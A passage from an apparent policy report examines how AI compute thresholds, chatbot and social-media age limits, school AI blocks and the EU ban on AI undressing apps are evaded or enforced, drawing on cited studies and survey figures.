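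Distillation, one form of reuse, shows how little computation some of these methods need. Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, using 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and then trains it on another trillion tokens written by a much stronger 500-billion-parameter model. The extra training takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if the developer has to count both, the total is about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the EU's threshold. Training the stronger model may have taken many times more computation, but another developer did that training. If Moonshot did distil Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, as the White House says, it benefited from Anthropic's training run in this way.

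Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar improvements can raise a model's performance as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 20. For the same 70-billion-parameter model, that would be equivalent to training with between 3.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model could then perform like one above the EU's threshold, or even California's, while legally remaining below both.

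California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A small firm that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it has used far fewer, so it seems to escape a frontier developer's duties even if its changes make the model more dangerous.

Computation during use is harder still to regulate with thresholds. A model often does better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. A customer could use 100 times as much computation on each answer without changing the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore considers thresholds useful for screening models at the training stage, but not for governing what happens afterwards.

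Training a smaller model just to stay under a threshold is a less worrying tactic. Heim and Koessler point out that using less computation generally produces a weaker model, so a developer that avoids the law this way also reduces the risk. The methods Pistillo and Villalobos describe weaken this argument because they make the training total an unreliable measure of what the model can do.

### Under-reporting, split runs and smuggled chips

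The simplest way to break these laws would be to report a false compute figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it examines rely on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. This shows that developers could misreport, but it isn't evidence that any have. A large developer would have to keep a false figure consistent with its accounts, its cloud provider's bills and what its engineers know, and any of those engineers could report it. Cloud companies could also report the figures, as employers report wages to tax authorities, but this wouldn't cover developers that own their data centres.

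A developer could instead split a training run among many small sites so that no single data centre attracts attention. Chips in one building normally exchange data at very high speed, but newer methods let distant groups of chips work separately for a while and share compressed updates over the internet. Engineers have trained a 72-billion-parameter model, Covenant-72B, this way. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated much larger runs over ordinary internet connections. He estimates that a developer could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP with about $31 million of hardware and 10²⁶ FLOP with about $3.8 billion, using sites too small for any proposed registration rule to cover.

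These results are less worrying for existing laws than they seem, because training this way wastes so much computation. In Rahman's simulation, the $31 million run produces a model only as good as one trained in a normal data centre with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the developer could have trained openly without crossing the EU's threshold. The $3.8 billion run is equivalent to an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below California's threshold. Rahman was looking for the cheapest way to reach a given amount of raw computation, so a developer that cared about model quality might do better, and the methods are improving. But current laws don't require developers to register data centres, so developers have little reason to go to this trouble to evade them.

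Split runs are a bigger threat to the stricter international proposals. Rahman estimates that exceeding a 10²⁴ limit would take only $1.6 million of hardware, with little loss of efficiency. He recommends registering groups of chips by their memory as well as their speed, tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. Examining accounts could easily miss a $1.6 million purchase, though it would probably catch one of several billion dollars.

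Chip smuggling violates export controls, not compute thresholds, but it puts hardware where regulators do not expect it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That wide range shows how little outsiders can see of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips. Running at 40% of full speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two months, but would need more than a year and a half to reach 10²⁶.

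Smuggling on a scale that prosecutors have already uncovered could supply enough chips for a training run above the EU's threshold, though this does not show that anyone has used smuggled chips to hide one. A foreign developer that sells its model in the EU has to follow the AI Act wherever its chips came from, but European officials would find it difficult to check what happened in a data centre in China.

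### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, published a prominent criticism of compute thresholds in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They accept that the proxy is imperfect, but reply that a threshold should only be a first filter for identifying which models regulators should look at. Tests of a model's capabilities should then help determine what precautions its developer has to take. They argue that Hooker misdescribes the EU Act and the American executive order, which mostly used thresholds in this way.

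This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. A developer whose model turns out to be safe has lost some time and money on paperwork and testing, but does not have to keep expensive safeguards forever. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold never reaches the tests that could correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler reply that other rules should partly cover such models. The executive order's lower threshold for biological models was meant to do this, but it ended with the order.

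Official advice has since moved towards Heim and Koessler's position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which expert advisers wrote for the state, concluded that regulators should not rely on training computation alone and that it may work best as a cheap initial filter. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

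Hooker's warning about obsolescence has also held up fairly well. Rahman cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 was below the 10²⁶ threshold that California adopted the following month. Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ suggests that the leading models of late 2026 are well above the threshold, so it is not obsolete yet. But a threshold that may exclude one of the best models of its time is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

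Regulators could use test scores, revenue or the number of users instead of compute, but test scores are not available until a developer has trained the model, and a dangerous model may have few users. The incidents of 2026 make early warning more valuable, because several models caused trouble during testing, before or apart from any public release. The best arrangement is probably to require developers to notify the regulator before training a model above a compute threshold, and to let the regulator add models that fall below the threshold but perform as well as those above it. The EU Act already gives the Commission the power to add such models. The Commission can only use this power on models it knows about, so it also needs outside testers to look for capable models below the threshold.

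## Bans on use by children, in schools and for undressing images

Age limits on chatbots and social media affect millions of children, many of whom want to get around them, whereas compute thresholds apply to a handful of developers. Australia has banned under-16s from holding social media accounts, New York and Los Angeles have restricted AI in schools, and the European Union has banned AI systems that undress people in photographs. These rules are all recent, and they differ in whether they require checks on accounts, devices or suppliers.

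### Age limits on chatbots

Anthropic offers Claude only to adults. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, users must confirm that they are 18 or over when they create an account, and the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. Users can recover a disabled account by proving their age to Yoti, an outside company, with an identity document, Yoti's own app or a selfie that software uses to estimate their age. Yoti tells Anthropic only whether they passed.

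Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would deactivate the accounts of suspected under-18s, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*, and Anthropic's help page stated by May 2026 that minors could not use Claude. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a blog post about users' complaints, wrongly dated the ban to the week to 11 September 2026. One user quoted in the post threatened to "simply cancel and use an open model" if Anthropic asked for ID. A teenager could do the same, because nobody checks the age of someone running a model on their own computer.

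Some age checks now happen on the device. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that new laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share them with app developers, and that Claude's mobile app uses this information to block users under 18. This check is harder to get around than a tick-box, but a child who borrows a parent's phone would presumably pass as an adult.

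OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT, and its *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes parental controls that a parent can use until the teenager becomes an adult. A 16-year-old has to lie to use Claude and, if the lie works, gets the same service as an adult. The same teenager has less reason to lie to ChatGPT, which they can use openly with some supervision. A looser age limit may therefore protect some teenagers better, although it gives up on keeping them out entirely.

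### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Researchers know more about Australia's social media ban because they surveyed children before and after it began. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Children and their parents face no penalty, so a 14-year-old's TikTok account is evidence about how well TikTok is complying, not an offence by the child. Children can still watch anything a platform shows to people who aren't logged in.

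*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 85% of the under-16s in its sample were still using restricted platforms. The study came out in June 2026, six months after the ban began, but its follow-up survey was done at about three months. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, covers almost the same period with a larger sample.

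| Study | What children reported | Ages | Before the ban | About three months in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Used a restricted platform in the past week | 12–13 | 95% | 86%* |
| Barnes and colleagues | Used a restricted platform in the past week | 14–15 | 98% | 89%* |
| Barnes and colleagues | Used social media every day | 14–15 | 78% | 69% |
| eSafety Commissioner | Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 10–15 | 85.9% | 81.5% |
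| eSafety Commissioner | Had an account on a restricted platform | 10–15 | 52.4% | 42.1% |

\* Probably too low, because the calculation seems to include children who had dropped out of the study.

The nine-point falls in the first two rows are probably not real. They appear to come from counting the 26 under-16s who dropped out of the study as if they had stopped using the platforms. Of the roughly 310 under-16s who completed the follow-up, 295 (95%) had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 96% of the whole group before the ban.

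The study's main statistical test does not settle whether the ban worked. It compared children just under 16 with those just over 16, assuming the two groups would otherwise behave alike. It estimated that the ban reduced daily use by 5 percentage points, but the range of uncertainty ran from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83. Only 87 participants were close enough to their sixteenth birthday to be included in the comparison. News reports that the study found no clear effect are accurate, but the test would probably not have detected even a large effect.

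The regulator's figures are more informative, and they show a modest effect. The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, while the share using the platforms fell much less. On YouTube, for example, the share with an account dropped from 33.2% to 23.3%, but the number of children watching did not fall significantly, probably because nobody needs an account to watch. More children also used Pinterest, which the ban did not cover.

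### Why so many accounts survived

Most of the children who kept their accounts did not need a sophisticated workaround. When the regulator asked why they still had one, the most common reason was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age (50.2%). Children also said that the account listed a false age of 16 or above (37.1%) or that the platform had wrongly estimated their age (18.2%). Help from parents was less common. Barnes and colleagues found that only 2–3% of under-16s who used restricted platforms did so through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Among 12- and 13-year-olds, 29% used someone else's account.

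So the main failure in the first three months was by about ten large companies rather than hundreds of thousands of disobedient children, which should make it easier to correct. Barnes and colleagues cite British research in which visits to pornographic websites fell by 30–50% after age checks began. Subscriptions to some VPNs rose by more than 1,000% at about the same time, so part of that fall may be due to British users appearing to be abroad.

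The Australian government has responded with a bill that would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand companies' board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October it was also preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over the ban (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). The follow-up surveys were done before these steps, in about March and April 2026, so they measured a ban with little enforcement. The companies may also win in court. Australia's High Court began hearing two challenges to the law on 3 November, including one from Reddit, which says the law limits political expression (EconoTimes, 2026, *Australia’s High Court Hears Challenges to Under-16 Social Media Law*).

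The government has defended the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Teenagers also break drinking-age laws, but a shop assistant can at least look at the person buying alcohol. A platform cannot see its users, but unlike a shop, it can check an account again at any time.

### Whether friends will leave together

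Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, are more pessimistic. They surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026 and concluded that only about 27% of the 14- and 15-year-olds were complying. In that age group, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. Barnes and colleagues found a much higher figure than 63.8%, possibly because they recruited partly through social media advertisements, which are more likely to reach people who use social media.

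Bursztyn and colleagues also asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to comply before they would too. The average answer was around three-quarters. Suppose 27% comply today, but only 22% are willing to when so few others do. Some of the 27% will return to the platforms, which makes compliance less attractive to the rest, so more of them return. The researchers calculate that the decline would stop at about 18%.

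This is a tipping point, but it works differently from the one in Kleiman's car park, where extra violators dilute each person's risk of punishment. Children face no punishment, and extra violators make the platforms more worth using. Children who complied said it was harder to keep up with friends, and teenagers thought of those who complied as less popular, so the others have little reason to copy them.

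The prediction rests on what teenagers say they would do, and people often predict their own behavior wrongly. It also assumes that enforcement stays as weak as it was in early 2026. If a platform closes an account and reliably blocks the next one, the owner's threshold no longer matters. The regulator's survey also gives some reason for optimism. The share of children who agreed that most kids their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the ban may work better on young children who have not started using social media, since they have no accounts or online friendships to give up. Such an effect would take years to appear in the data.

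As an early side effect of the ban, the share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. About two-thirds of parents supported the ban both before and after it began, so many may have believed it was working.

### School filters and private phones

On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a one-year pause on students' use of generative AI, from nursery classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade, when students are about 13. SmarterArticles' *Three Years to Adopt, One Summer to Undo* (2026) puts the number affected at nearly 600,000. The pause exempts assistive technology for disabled students, tools for students learning English, and centrally approved teaching programmes. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work. High schools are mostly exempt, though the city bans companion chatbots for all ages.

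For the 2026–27 school year, the Los Angeles school district is blocking generative AI for all students on the devices it issues, which affects roughly 378,000 pupils by one count. Previously, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools if a teacher told them to. The block began at the start of term, but many parents learned of it only at a committee meeting on 2 September, where a board member, Nick Melvoin, said he did not think the block was "well-publicised".

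Schools in Los Angeles block chatbots with web-filtering software called Lightspeed. A pupil who types a chatbot's address into a school laptop sees a message that the category is not permitted. The filter also applies on a pupil's own laptop while they are signed in to their school profile, but they can sign out. It has no effect on a private phone with its own mobile connection. A teacher may notice the phone in a lesson, but nobody from the school will notice it at home, where pupils do their homework.

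Whether this matters depends on the ban's purpose. The ban should work well to stop schools from giving AI to young children, because the city is regulating its own schools and suppliers and doesn't have to catch any pupils. New York also plans to switch off AI features in 38 citywide software contracts, including a reading tutor that 222 schools use. But a filter can do little beyond the classroom to make 14-year-olds write their own essays, and it may widen the gap between pupils who own a phone or laptop and those who have only the school's device.

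Schools have other ways to protect learning, such as setting more work in class. They could also ask parents to limit AI at home, but parents may want better evidence first. SmarterArticles looked at three recent studies cited in support of the bans and found that all three were about university students or staff.

### The EU ban on undressing apps

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that create realistic images or videos of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of a person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. In an audit on the morning the ban took effect, the news outlet Indicator found that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of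 more than 38 million worldwide.

Indicator also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites, because using a real person's photo without consent would have been wrong. None rejected the picture for its content, eight began to undress the figure without asking for payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. But the ban protects identifiable people, so undressing an invented one does not prove that a site broke it. The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming that they have consent. This probably stops few people, though the test could not measure how many.

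An audit on the first day can't show that the ban has failed. Regulators need time to identify an operator, gather evidence and order a site to close, and they had only had a few hours. The audit does show that most of the leading sites did not shut down voluntarily. Sweden's file-sharing law, by contrast, changed behaviour on its first day. Repeating the audit in six months or a year, and comparing the number of visits from the EU, will be more useful.

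Indicator suggests making later audits more conclusive by giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads, or by creating a legal exemption that lets testers use photographs donated by real people.

### Ten large platforms and many small sites

The undressing ban is easier to defend morally than the Australian one, but it may be harder to enforce. Hardly anyone will publicly defend making sexual images of people without their consent, whereas many teenagers, and some of their parents, see nothing wrong with a 15-year-old using Instagram. But Meta and TikTok have a lot of revenue to lose and already run systems that could check every account. An undressing site may have an anonymous owner outside the EU who ignores fines and can reopen it under a new name.

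The best targets in Europe may therefore be the companies the sites depend on. Indicator found that the sites relied on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta was running advertisements for the platform behind one of them. These firms have little to gain from such customers, as printer makers lost few sales by blocking copies of banknotes. If they withdrew their services, the sites would become slower, harder to find and less profitable.

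That would not remove the technology. At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and someone with the right hardware can run a similar model at home. Most of the people behind those 6.3 million visits probably would not do that, but some would, and the police would have to find them one at a time, usually after a victim had seen the picture.
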